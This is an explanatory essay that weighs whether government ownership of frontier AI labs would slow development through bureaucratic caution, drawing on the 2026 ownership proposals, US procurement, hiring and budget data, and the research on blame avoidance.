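# Would State Ownership Slow AI Development Through Bureaucratic Caution?

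## What the argument claims and who makes it

State ownership of AI development means that a government owns, runs or directs an organisation that trains AI models. It is rare among the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. Private labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are owned by founders, investors or public shareholders, build most of them. Governments already own railways, oil companies and nuclear laboratories, and since 2025 the United States has bought stakes in private firms at an unusual rate. In 2026 American politicians, commentators and, by press accounts, OpenAI itself proposed extending public ownership to AI. These proposals revived an old argument about how public ownership affects the pace of technical work.

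The argument is that a state developer, meaning an AI developer that a government majority-owns, runs or directs, would move more slowly than a private lab because of bureaucratic caution. Bureaucratic caution means delay caused by public rules, political aversion to risk and officials who avoid blame. It excludes delay caused by shortages of money, talent or chips, because those would slow a private lab too.

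### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state owner brings public rules on purchasing, hiring, pay, budgets, review and audit, which a private lab does not face.
2. Those rules cost time.
3. Officials lose more from a visible failure than they gain from a success, so they wait, or pick the safer option.
4. Nothing else that the state brings makes up for the lost time.
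5. Therefore the state developer is slower than the private lab would have been.

Rules and fear of blame can each cause delay without the other. If Congress exempted an AI laboratory from purchasing law, its director could still put off decisions for fear of a hearing. A director willing to take risks could still spend eight months waiting for permission to buy chips.

Rules slow projects mostly through approval points, steps at which a person or body must agree before work goes on. An approval point delays a project only if the work has to wait for it. A laboratory that orders its chips a year early loses no time to a six-month purchasing procedure, but a one-week sign-off before every training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) adds directly to the schedule. The number of rules that apply to an agency is therefore a poor guide to how much later its models will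 arrive.

The argument about officials is that the public notices the harm a release causes more readily than the benefits lost by delaying one. If a state developer releases a model and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, reporters will ask who approved the release. If the same official had held back a useful model for six months, nobody would have written about it, because nobody could identify the people the model would have helped. An official who notices this will practise blame avoidance, which means choosing the option least likely to bring personal or political blame, even when another has better expected results. Private managers fear blame too, but they usually hold shares, and a successful launch can make them rich.

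Most of the dispute is over the premise that nothing offsets the delay. Let W be the months of work a private lab would need, k the factor by which the state's money, chips or legal powers speed up that work, and D the months that rules and caution add. The state developer then takes W/k + D months, so it is slower only if D is greater than W(1 − 1/k). For example, if a project would take a private lab twelve months and the state makes the work go one and a half times as fast, the break-even delay is four months. A state developer held up for three months would still finish first. The argument as usually put assumes that k equals 1, which means any delay makes the state developer slower. If public pay scales drive the best researchers away, k falls below 1 and the state developer is slower even without added delay.

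The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, comes closest to defending this premise, in *The government has no business in AI*. It argues that a public developer would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as the richest companies in history, and would choose data-centre sites by what legislators will accept. It also expects political conditions, such as union labour or American-made equipment, like those it says Congress attached to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. These points show that the state would get no discount, but they don't rule out its simply paying more, and a government has powers over land and electricity supply that no company has. The institute's examples of public failure are the broken launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, and the billions that the tax authority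 needed to replace software in a nearly extinct programming language. Both are real cases of slow public software, but they come from administrative agencies, so they are a loose fit for a research laboratory that already employs the people who built the leading models.

The racing worry is the opposite claim, that state ownership would make countries speed up AI development to beat their rivals. It contradicts the no-offset premise, since a government that expects AI to decide wars can outspend any company and waive its own rules. If falling behind a rival power would end officials' careers, they would also avoid blame by hurrying. Both claims can be true, since a national project may run late and still frighten another country into starting its own.

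### What "slower" can mean

People who say state ownership would slow AI may mean that it would slow the developer itself, progress at the frontier, or the adoption of AI. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

The narrowest claim is that a state-owned developer would take longer to reach a given capability than the private lab it replaced. Direct evidence includes purchasing times, hiring times, budget cycles, the records of state nuclear and computing programmes, and the number of months by which existing state-run AI developers trail the frontier. This lag is the easiest figure to misuse, because a state developer with few chips would trail whatever its attitude to risk.

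A claim about the frontier is much stronger, since it concerns the date at which anybody reaches a given capability. If a government took over one of five evenly matched labs and slowed it down, the other four would set that date. A merged project, meaning a single state-directed developer that absorbs a country's leading labs and their computing power, would leave only foreign and smaller rivals to set it. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has examined that case for a single Western project. The delay would depend on how far the developers still free to run are behind the leaders. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading American labs. (Bruce Schneier is a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders is not the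 senator of the same surname.) If they are right, and if the followers do not depend on copying the leaders, then an American takeover that stopped the leading labs altogether would hold back the frontier by only those few months.

The third possible meaning is the spread of AI into use, or how soon firms, schools, hospitals and individuals take up existing systems. Adoption surveys are relevant here, as are public services like Healthcare.gov, which are better evidence on this than on the pace of research. A state developer could be slow to build systems but quick to spread them, for instance by giving models away. Schneier and Sanders accepted that trade-off in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). They conceded that ethical scrutiny, political constraints and the lack of competition might lower the quality of publicly funded AI and slow innovation, but judged that broader access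 would be worth it. They also doubted that the disadvantage was certain, and pointed to open-source developers as proof that private companies are not always the most inventive.

### Forms of ownership

How far the premises apply depends on what the state would own. The usual forms, from weakest to strongest, are these.

| Form | What the state holds | Who decides on research, pay and purchasing |
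|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | Less than half of the shares, with no votes or capped votes; sometimes only warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price | The company's managers |
| Veto ("golden") share | A special share that lets the state block certain decisions, however little of the company it owns | The company's managers, unless the state blocks them |
| Majority-owned company | More than half of the votes, and with them the choice of the board | Managers who answer to that board, under company law and any public rules that the legislature adds |
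| Government-owned, contractor-run laboratory | The site, the equipment and the mission | A university or firm that employs the staff under contract, within a budget that the legislature votes |
| Government agency | The whole organisation | Officials, under public pay, purchasing and budget law |

The argument was meant for state developers in the full sense, which are majority state-owned companies, contractor-run laboratories and agencies, but even these operate under very different rules. A contractor can hire a physicist faster than the civil service would and pay her more, which is one reason the United States runs most of its national laboratories through contractors.

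The argument's premises barely apply to passive stakes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that governments hold any AI shares through a separate public fund, cap or suspend their votes, and either avoid board seats or leave them to independent trustees. No official could then use the shares to delay development. Any remaining slowdown would have to come from managers trying to please a shareholder that could also regulate them.

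A veto share adds one approval point. The U.S. government took one, called a golden share, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reports that the Trump administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. So a veto share can block a business decision for political reasons. The case is weaker evidence about research, because forbidding a closure keeps existing work going and doesn't show how long a new project would wait for approval.

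### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's reported offer would be a weak form of state ownership, because a 5 percent stake would not let the government pass or block a shareholder resolution by itself. In July 2026 news reports said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had discussed proposing a stake of that size for the US government. He also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, so that the public could share in the industry's growth. In late November Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described the offer as reported in July and mentioned no deal.

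The government might not need legislation to take a stake of this kind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts federal holdings in 41 companies under the second Trump administration, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, published in December 2026. A Cato analyst told CBS that the administration had acquired these holdings without congressional approval. The largest is a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. By December, Trump had also said that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, whose chips most labs use to train their models.

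Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is much higher on the scale. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which his office announced on 18 June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The President would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan congressional list, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions it thought harmful to Americans and press for better ones. According to *No One Can Control the Future*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the government would also have seats on the boards. Exactly half of the votes can block any resolution that needs a majority but is one vote short of passing one, so the plan falls between a veto share and majority ownership.

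How much delay the bill would cause depends partly on whether companies need the commission's consent before they act. A slow or deadlocked commission would hold up every decision that required its consent, but it would cause no delay if companies could proceed until it voted to stop them. The announcement refers to blocking decisions, which suggests that companies could proceed by default, although board seats would let the commission's representatives raise objections much earlier.

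The fund would also pay an annual dividend, starting at 5 percent, which at $7 trillion comes to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A commission that sends everyone a cheque has a reason to let the companies grow. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, make the related objection that companies may accept such a scheme because they expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. Private labs today face a regulator with no financial interest in their success. The scheme would weaken that check, and a partly public lab could end up moving faster than a private one.

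As of early December 2026, Senator Sanders's plan was still a bill. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) covered its text on the day he introduced it. Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill would lapse unless Congress passed it before the session closed at the start of January 2027. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, as The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reported. He also planned to reintroduce a separate bill in 2027 to suspend the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to an Axios report that the Romanian news site HotNews.ro summarised. He evidently does not think public shares would slow AI development enough.

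Other writers want full public operation. In their August essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that if financial markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the United States should take over both companies and split them in two. Local or regional public bodies would run the computing side like a water or power utility. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, with pay in line with the civil service. The essay treats national laboratories and government agencies as the same thing, but the difference matters for speed. Civil-service pay would create the talent problem that the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites, and a contractor-run laboratory could avoid much of it. Schneier and Sanders say the timing of any collapse is unclear. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, starts from the senator's 50 percent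 and argues for going further. Both pieces are essays, not bills.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's article attacks the columnist Ezra Klein's idea of a "public option", a government-built model that would compete with private ones. The state would become a developer itself, and private labs would stay as they are. If the state developer were slow, its users would suffer, but frontier AI development would hardly slow down.

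### One premise, opposite conclusions

Critics of these plans reject them on the grounds that they would slow AI development. Thierer gives the most developed version of this argument. He separates "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and argues that both replace competition with political decisions. Officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates would follow. He writes that bureaucracies "excel at preserving existing structures and procedures", so disruptive work would suffer most.

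For historical evidence, he relies mainly on Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board, which set their routes and prices, so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only cure. The example is strong evidence that officials do harm when they shield established firms from newcomers. But the airlines were regulated private companies, and the fault Kahn found was favouritism. A government that favoured the leading labs might well slow the field by keeping out challengers, even if those labs worked as fast as before.

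Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial-data company and a former mayor of New York, states the premise about blame plainly. In an op-ed carried by The Korea Herald, he warned that the more taxpayers' money is at stake, the more companies will "stick with politically safe decisions" (covered on 21 July in Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*). American AI firms lead, in his view, because they can try far-out ideas and tolerate failure. Bloomberg applies this argument to minority stakes too, but there he has to assume that a private company's managers, whose pay still depends on success, would worry more about political embarrassment than profit. That is plausible for a firm that depends on government contracts, but less so for one that has sold the government 5 percent and earns its money from subscribers. He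 offers the inefficiency of American defence contractors as a warning, but those companies depend on the government as a customer, whoever owns their shares.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, makes the bluntest version of the argument in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*. It says that a government seat in the boardrooms of frontier labs would bring progress "to a screeching halt" because Washington moves as slowly as a committee. It gives no example of a company that slowed down after the government bought shares in it, and its members have an interest in keeping the government out.

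The economist Tyler Cowen, who often appears among these critics, prefers private control for reasons other than speed in his own posts of March 2026. On Marginal Revolution (2026), his blog with Alex Tabarrok, he said that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration. He added that a federal government which feels it has no control will "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants steady, limited interference that gives officials some control and the feeling of control. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), where he quotes the end of a column for The Free Press, the greatest danger is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself". Cowen would have less to fear if he believed that a state developer would fall years behind, because that danger requires a government with excellent AI.

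People who want AI to slow down can count the delay that critics predict as a benefit. Senator Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and according to HotNews.ro, he argued in June that public ownership of half the shares would make AI companies easier to regulate. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to replace competing labs' training runs with a limit on computing that reflects cost and public benefit. Under either proposal, someone would choose to slow AI and could later reverse that choice. Bureaucratic caution causes delay that nobody chose, and it would slow safety tests as readily as new models. The argument for public ownership based on its red tape is therefore different from, and weaker than, the argument based on the vote it would give the public.

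Critics of public ownership and people who fear AI both claim that state ownership would slow AI development, but their agreement is little evidence for the claim because it is useful to both sides. It gives critics a reason to oppose public ownership and people who fear AI a reason to support it. Neither side has needed to measure the delay to make its argument, and Thierer, Bloomberg and NetChoice do not say how many months a public owner would add.

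## Estimating the delay from purchasing, hiring and budget rules

Purchasing, hiring and budget procedures, unlike caution, produce dated records, so the part of the delay D that comes from public rules can be measured. How much of this delay a proposal would cause depends on the owner's legal form, and several forms would cause almost none.

### Which owners bring which rules

The main US purchasing rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers purchases that executive agencies, including corporations the government wholly owns, make with money appropriated by Congress. It does not cover a company that the government owns only part of, even if that part is a controlling stake. The Treasury held about 61 percent of General Motors after the 2009 rescue, and GM kept buying steel and parts as private carmakers do. The limits on its executives' pay came from the bailout law, which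 applied to firms that took rescue money regardless of the size of the government's stake.

Purchasing law therefore adds no delay at the 41 federal holdings that the Cato Institute counted, and it would add none at OpenAI if the government took a 5 percent stake. It would also add none under Senator Sanders's plan for half of the shares, unless Congress wrote purchasing rules into the bill.

A wholly owned developer would be subject to federal purchasing, hiring and budget rules by default, but Congress could exempt it. Few of these rules apply to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a wholly owned federal corporation that has sold electricity since the 1930s. Its founding statute sets its own purchasing requirements. It appoints staff outside civil-service law and pays its chief executive several million dollars a year. Its income comes from customers' bills, so it doesn't have to wait for Congress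 to vote on its funding each year.

Contractor-run laboratories such as Los Alamos fall in between. The university or firm in charge buys under a purchasing system approved by the Department of Energy and needs the department's consent for large subcontracts. Losing bidders usually can't challenge those purchases through the federal protest system. The contractor sets salaries, though federal rules cap the government's reimbursement for an executive's pay at somewhat over $600,000 a year. Congress still votes on the laboratories' funding each year.

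Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a "body governed by public law" must follow public purchasing rules. An organisation is such a body if it has legal personality, it exists to meet needs in the general interest that are not industrial or commercial, and public authorities provide most of its finance, supervise its management or appoint more than half of its board. A national AI institute funded mainly by ministry grants would meet all three conditions. A state-owned company that competed in the market, sought a profit and bore its own losses would probably fail the purpose condition, even if the state held every share.

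### Buying the chips

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy a cluster, meaning thousands of AI chips wired together to work as one machine, for more than $250 million. Staff first research the market, write a specification and get an acquisition plan approved. The Department of Defense tracks twelve milestones for purchases of this size, including four approvals, which cover the plan, any decision to avoid competition, and the negotiating position before and after talks.

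The department set up the tracker to find out how the time is spent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found large gaps in the tracker's data, so there is no dependable average for the planning stage. The military services complained that filling in the tracker was burdensome and duplicated their own systems.

The figures for the next stages are much better. The agency issues a solicitation, bidders reply, evaluators score the bids on technical merit and price, and an official signs, sometimes after negotiations. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from solicitation to signature for every defence award above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The median was 322 days for new stand-alone contracts worth $250 million or more, and 129 days for orders of the same size under existing contracts.

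An agency can place an order that quickly only if someone has already negotiated the umbrella contract. Negotiating one worth $50 million or more took a median of 300 days in fiscal 2022. A new agency could use contracts that other departments have set up, but only to buy what those contracts cover.

The 322 days probably overstate the wait for chips, because the figure includes warships and other goods that, unlike chips, are not sold off the shelf. The median for information technology was only 25 days, but that category consists mostly of small purchases, so it is a poor guide to the wait for a cluster. Skipping competition did not reliably save time. In fiscal 2022 the median for stand-alone contracts above $50 million was 262 days with competition and 207 without, but in the previous year the uncompeted contracts took longer. GAO's 1995 audit *Information Technology Acquisition Time*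 found a much larger saving, with sole-source contracts of $25 million or more taking 58 percent less time than similar ones under open competition.

The law requires very little of this waiting. Under the EU directive, a buyer running an open tender must allow 30 days for electronic bids and then a standstill of at least ten days before signing, so it can lawfully sign about six weeks after publishing the tender. The other months are spent on drafting, scoring, checking and getting signatures.

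After the award, a losing bidder can protest to GAO, and a prompt protest normally suspends the contract until GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days. GAO upholds few protests. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, of which GAO decided 380 on the merits and upheld 53. But agencies often take corrective action voluntarily before GAO rules, and when those cases are counted, protesters got some relief 52 percent of the time, a measure that Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* explains. The same firm reports that filings have fallen 39 percent since 2016. Congress has tried to discourage protests further with a "loser pays" provision in the defence authorisation act for 2026, although Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) finds no wave of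 frivolous cases.

A bidder can also go to court, and there the delay has no fixed limit. The Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, in July 2018. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and signed replacements with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first asked for bids. By then the original specification was out of date. JEDI is an extreme case, but a contract for a national AI cluster would attract the same few bidders, and they would be just as able to sue.

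The last step is security authorisation. Before a federal system handles the agency's data, assessors must test its controls and an official must then sign an "authority to operate", accepting personal responsibility for the remaining risk. Estimates of how long this takes range from a few months to more than a year. Much of the work can overlap with construction if the assessors start early.

### Hiring and pay

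Federal agencies took 101 days on average to hire someone in fiscal 2024, and the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) set a target of 80 days for both years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits the 101 days into 55 from the request to the candidate's acceptance and 46 from acceptance to the first day at work. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, needed about 103 days to fill key posts in the same year, according to its Office of Inspector General.

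Only the time beyond what private hiring takes counts towards D. In surveys of American employers, private hiring generally takes around six weeks, so the public process takes roughly two months longer per person. A developer that knows a year ahead whom it needs can plan around the delay, but this is harder for classified work, because a new top-secret clearance took about eight months in 2024.

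Political decisions can stop hiring altogether. Since January 2025 the President has issued several directives restricting federal hiring, according to GAO, and in the first half of that year about 134,000 employees left while agencies hired about 66,000. In late 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit technologists, and its first recruit started in May 2026, as OPM's director said in WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026).

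Pay is the bigger obstacle. The ordinary civil-service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Senior researchers at private labs can earn several times that in salary and shares, and the press reported some offers in the tens of millions of dollars in 2025. If a government converted an existing lab into an agency, slow hiring would affect only replacements, but the pay scale would affect everyone from the first day. This would affect the speed factor k more than D.

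Some evidence points the other way. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wants private bodies to oversee AI, has good reason to stress the weaknesses of public employers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep experts away. Yet he concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people who accepted those terms for the sake of public service. The institutes needed dozens of experts, though, and a frontier developer needs hundreds or thousands, many of whom would have to take a large pay cut to stay.

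### Annual budgets

A federal agency can't commit money before Congress approves it. It usually plans a new project about eighteen months before the fiscal year that will fund it, so an agency that sees the need for a cluster in the spring of 2026 would normally request it in the budget for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. A private lab can sign a contract for chips as soon as its board and lenders agree.

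Congress then tends to be late, having passed all of its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the present budget calendar began in 1977. Until it passes them, it relies on continuing resolutions, which keep agencies running at roughly last year's rate and, especially in defence, bar "new starts", or projects that had no money the year before. For fiscal 2024 the defence bill became law in late March, almost six months into the year. A state developer whose next cluster counted as a new start would have spent those months waiting, regardless of its director's attitude to risk. When Congress fails to pass even temporary funding, agencies shut down, as they did for 43 days from 1 October 2025.

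Ball also describes a slower kind of damage, underfunding. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, but Congress still hasn't given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and its outdated computer systems make the job harder. A government corporation with its own revenue, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, would avoid most of these problems, and a leading AI lab does have revenue.

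### Adding up the stages

The favorite private benchmark of critics of public projects is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the build time as 122 days, compared with the 24 months others had told the company to expect, and claims that xAI then doubled the cluster in 92 days. NVIDIA (2024) repeats the 122 days and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

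Both companies were advertising, and the figure leaves out the time xAI spent obtaining the chips. Some of the speed came from choices a public body would struggle to copy. xAI moved into an existing factory and ran gas turbines there for about a year before the county granted an air permit. The company argued that temporary units did not need one.

The table adds up the public stages in two ways for a cluster costing more than $250 million. In one column, each stage starts only when the previous one ends. In the other, the agency places an order under an existing contract, nobody protests, and security work starts at the same time as construction. Both columns use xAI's build time, so the difference from a private buyer comes only from the rules.

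| Stage | End to end (days) | Overlapping, existing contract (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and planning | 120 | 120 | Assumption |
| Solicitation to award | 322 | 129 | GAO medians |
| Bid protest | 100 | 0 | Legal limit; no protest |
| Construction | 122 | 122 | xAI's stated time |
| Security authorisation | 180 | 58 | Assumption of 180 days, of which 122 overlap with construction |
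| **Total** | **844** | **429** | |

If a private buyer spends 60 days on planning and negotiation and then 122 on construction, it finishes in 182 days. The public buyer finishes 662 days later (about 22 months) in one case and 247 days later (about eight months) in the other. These figures illustrate the range and don't forecast any particular purchase, since most awards draw no protest and adding up the median times for each step doesn't give the median for the whole process. They also assume that the money is already available. Waiting for a late spending bill could add up to six months in either case.

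The delay would be shorter if construction were slower. If construction took the 24 months that others told xAI to expect, the security work would be finished in that time, and the well-organised agency would trail by about six months. The delay would also occur only once if the agency ordered each new cluster while still installing the last.

Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, is a real case for checking the purchasing estimate. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, who helped build it, describe how it came about in *Isambard-AI* (2024). The government canvassed supercomputer centres at the start of July 2023, and in mid-July the University of Bristol offered a system of 3,000 chips. The ministry's first call came on 18 August, and the award was announced publicly on 13 September. By mid-October the university had run its own procurement and given the manufacturer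 HPE the contract for a machine of 5,448 chips, the government having asked for a larger system in the meantime.

The purchase took two months from the first call to a contract, while the Pentagon takes a median of 322 days for purchases of that size. The university was helped by already buying another supercomputer, Isambard 3, and by having a site with five megawatts of power. The site was on a science park where planning permission took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. The university also used a modular data centre, which arrives in sections on lorries. The first 168 chips were running about two weeks after their container arrived in March 2024. xAI took roughly as long to go from its first rack to training, but on a far larger scale.

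The complete machine took much longer. The team expected it to be in production by the end of 2024, but it launched on 17 July 2025, according to University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. That was 23 months after the first call, nearly six times as long as Colossus took, for about a twentieth of the chips. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives three to five years as the usual time for such systems. Purchasing took two of the 23 months. The rest was design, construction, delivery and installation, where speed depends heavily on a customer's budget and influence with suppliers. Isambard-AI therefore supports the claim that public supercomputers take longer than xAI's, but it is poor evidence that purchasing rules are the reason.

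### From months to capability

Converting a delay in months into a gap in capability requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. A common measure is the length of task an AI system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do it. If that length doubles every four months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(t/4) times as long as a developer t months behind can. A twelve-month delay is three doublings, or a factor of eight, so when the leader can complete a sixteen-hour task, the follower can complete a two-hour one.

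On the same assumption, the well-organised agency's eight-month delay means a factor of four, and the 22-month delay a factor of about 45. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If doubling took seven months, a year's delay would mean a factor of only 3.3.

A late cluster sets a developer back by less time than the cluster itself is delayed, because researchers keep working with the chips they have. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each contributed half, a year without new chips would set the developer back by about six months of progress, a factor of 2.8. A developer that was already short of chips would lose more.

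The delays can also be used as D when comparing W/k + D with W. For a project that a private lab would finish in two years, an eight-month delay leaves the state developer slower unless its advantages make the work go more than one and a half times as fast. A 22-month delay would require the work to go more than twelve times as fast, which no amount of money is likely to achieve. So whether the state can make up for its own procedures depends largely on how well it organises them, and that varies a lot even under one set of rules. In GAO's figures, research and development contracts took the Army a median of 247 days and the Navy 102.

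### Rules against discretion

*Procurement and Public Management* (1990), by Steven Kelman, a scholar of public management at Harvard, examines how federal agencies bought computers. It combines case studies of large purchases with a survey that compared government computer managers with managers in private companies. The government managers were less satisfied with their suppliers. Kelman blamed a fear of giving officials discretion. To prevent favouritism and corruption, the rules stopped officials from using what they knew, including whether a bidder had done bad work for them before. He thought the loss in quality outweighed the gain in honesty.

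The survey relied on managers' own opinions, and public and private buyers were buying different things. Still, Kelman had the chance to act on his argument when he ran the White House's procurement policy office from 1993 to 1997. During that time, Congress made it easier to order under umbrella contracts, which now takes 129 days, compared with 322 for a new contract.

The best experimental evidence comes from Pakistan. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports a field experiment run with the government of Punjab on 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The economists randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. Another got bonuses for good value, a third got both, and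 the last got neither. The officers bought generic goods such as paper and printer toner, so the economists could compare prices for items of the same quality.

Autonomy cut prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the officials who checked purchases tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average and helped only where these officials did not cause delays, which makes sense, since an officer can't earn a bonus by working harder on a purchase that is waiting for someone else's approval.

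The experiment measured prices rather than delay, and buying stationery in Punjab is very different from buying a cluster of AI chips. But it shows that checkers as well as buyers can cause delay, and that the same procedure costs more under some checkers than others. It also suggests that paying a state developer's AI managers more would achieve little if the government left every approval point in place.

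### Ways round the rules

Some American agencies can avoid most federal purchasing rules by using other-transaction agreements, which are contracts for research and prototypes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not cover. GAO will hear only narrow complaints about them. Congress has authorized particular agencies to use them, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and NASA, so a new AI agency would need that authority in its founding law. The Pentagon used one for its $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from technology companies, aims to go from problem statement to award in 60 to 90 days, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

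If the route took 90 days, it would cut the award stage in the slow column of the table by 232 days. Leaving out the protest as well would bring the total from 844 days to 512. The route would save the well-organised agency only 39 days, because that agency is already ordering under an existing contract. Both cases would still include planning and security authorisation.

The effect of the 2025 rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation is harder to estimate. President Trump ordered the rewrite that April, and officials went through the regulation to remove whatever no statute required. This gives buyers more discretion, much as Kelman wanted. But the duty to compete contracts openly and the right to protest are set by statute, so they will remain until Congress changes them. Past reforms give little reason to expect large purchases to become much faster. After the Pentagon began measuring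 its award times in 2018 and issued advice on shortening them, the median for all awards fell from 41 days to 32, but the median for awards of $50 million or more rose from 185 days to 255.

An order of 30 April 2026, described on the law blog Inside Government Contracts, makes fixed-price contracts the default and requires officials to justify any other kind in writing. GAO's median times are 77 days for stand-alone fixed-price contracts and 209 days for stand-alone contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs. The order saves no time on a computing cluster, though, because agencies already buy commercial goods such as chips at fixed prices. It also adds an approval step for research whose cost nobody can predict.

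Hiring rules have their own exemptions, but managers often don't use them. In fiscal 2024, 26 percent of hiring managers did not know which flexibilities they had, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Reaching OPM's target would save three weeks per hire. The administration's 2025 Merit Hiring Plan, outlined in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*, also aims to shorten the process, but faster hiring would not change the pay scale.

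The state can also save time in a way that no private buyer can. Under the Defense Production Act, a President can require suppliers to fill government orders before all others, a power similar to the wartime priority the Manhattan Project had. When chips are scarce, having Nvidia fill government orders first could save more months than the whole award stage takes.

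## Judging how officials respond to blame and political risk

Exemptions and priority powers save time only if officials are willing to use them. An official who signs an unusual order for a billion dollars' worth of chips can expect a hearing if the purchase goes wrong, while one who takes the slow route can say they followed the rules. How much caution adds to the delay D depends on how strongly officials prefer the slow route and whether anything pushes them to act faster.

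### Blame, credit and procedure

The idea that politicians fear blame more than they want credit goes back to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he traced it to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to a loss, or the threat of one, than to an equal gain. A politician who hands out equal gains and losses will therefore anger more people than they please. In a 2013 piece for Brookings, Weaver tied the idea to loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described.

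Only some of the tactics on Weaver's list would slow an AI project. Officials would delay it by keeping a decision off the agenda or by passing the decision to a commission that takes a year to report. Scapegoating happens after a failure and delays the project little. Jumping on the bandwagon, which means dropping an unpopular position to join the winning side, can speed a project up if the winning side wants to move quickly.

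Weaver wrote about elected politicians, but most approval points in a state developer would belong to appointed officials, who answer to politicians. Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan studied how politicians treat such officials, and their result is summarised in *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, published by The Mandarin, an Australian news site for the public service. Elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. The manager of a public laboratory should therefore expect more blame for a bad year than credit for a good one.

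James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of how American government agencies work, explains why such managers also learn to watch the rules more closely than the results. Wilson observed that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if a prisoner is beaten. Crime depends on many things outside a chief's control, whereas a breach of the custody rules is a specific event with an identifiable victim and culprit.

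Wilson's account would only partly fit an AI developer. Test scores measure a model's capabilities soon after training ends, so a director who falls behind can't blame outside causes as easily as a police chief can. Safety is more like policing, because nobody can count the accidents that a precaution prevented. On Wilson's reasoning, a state developer would rely more on procedure when releasing models than when building them.

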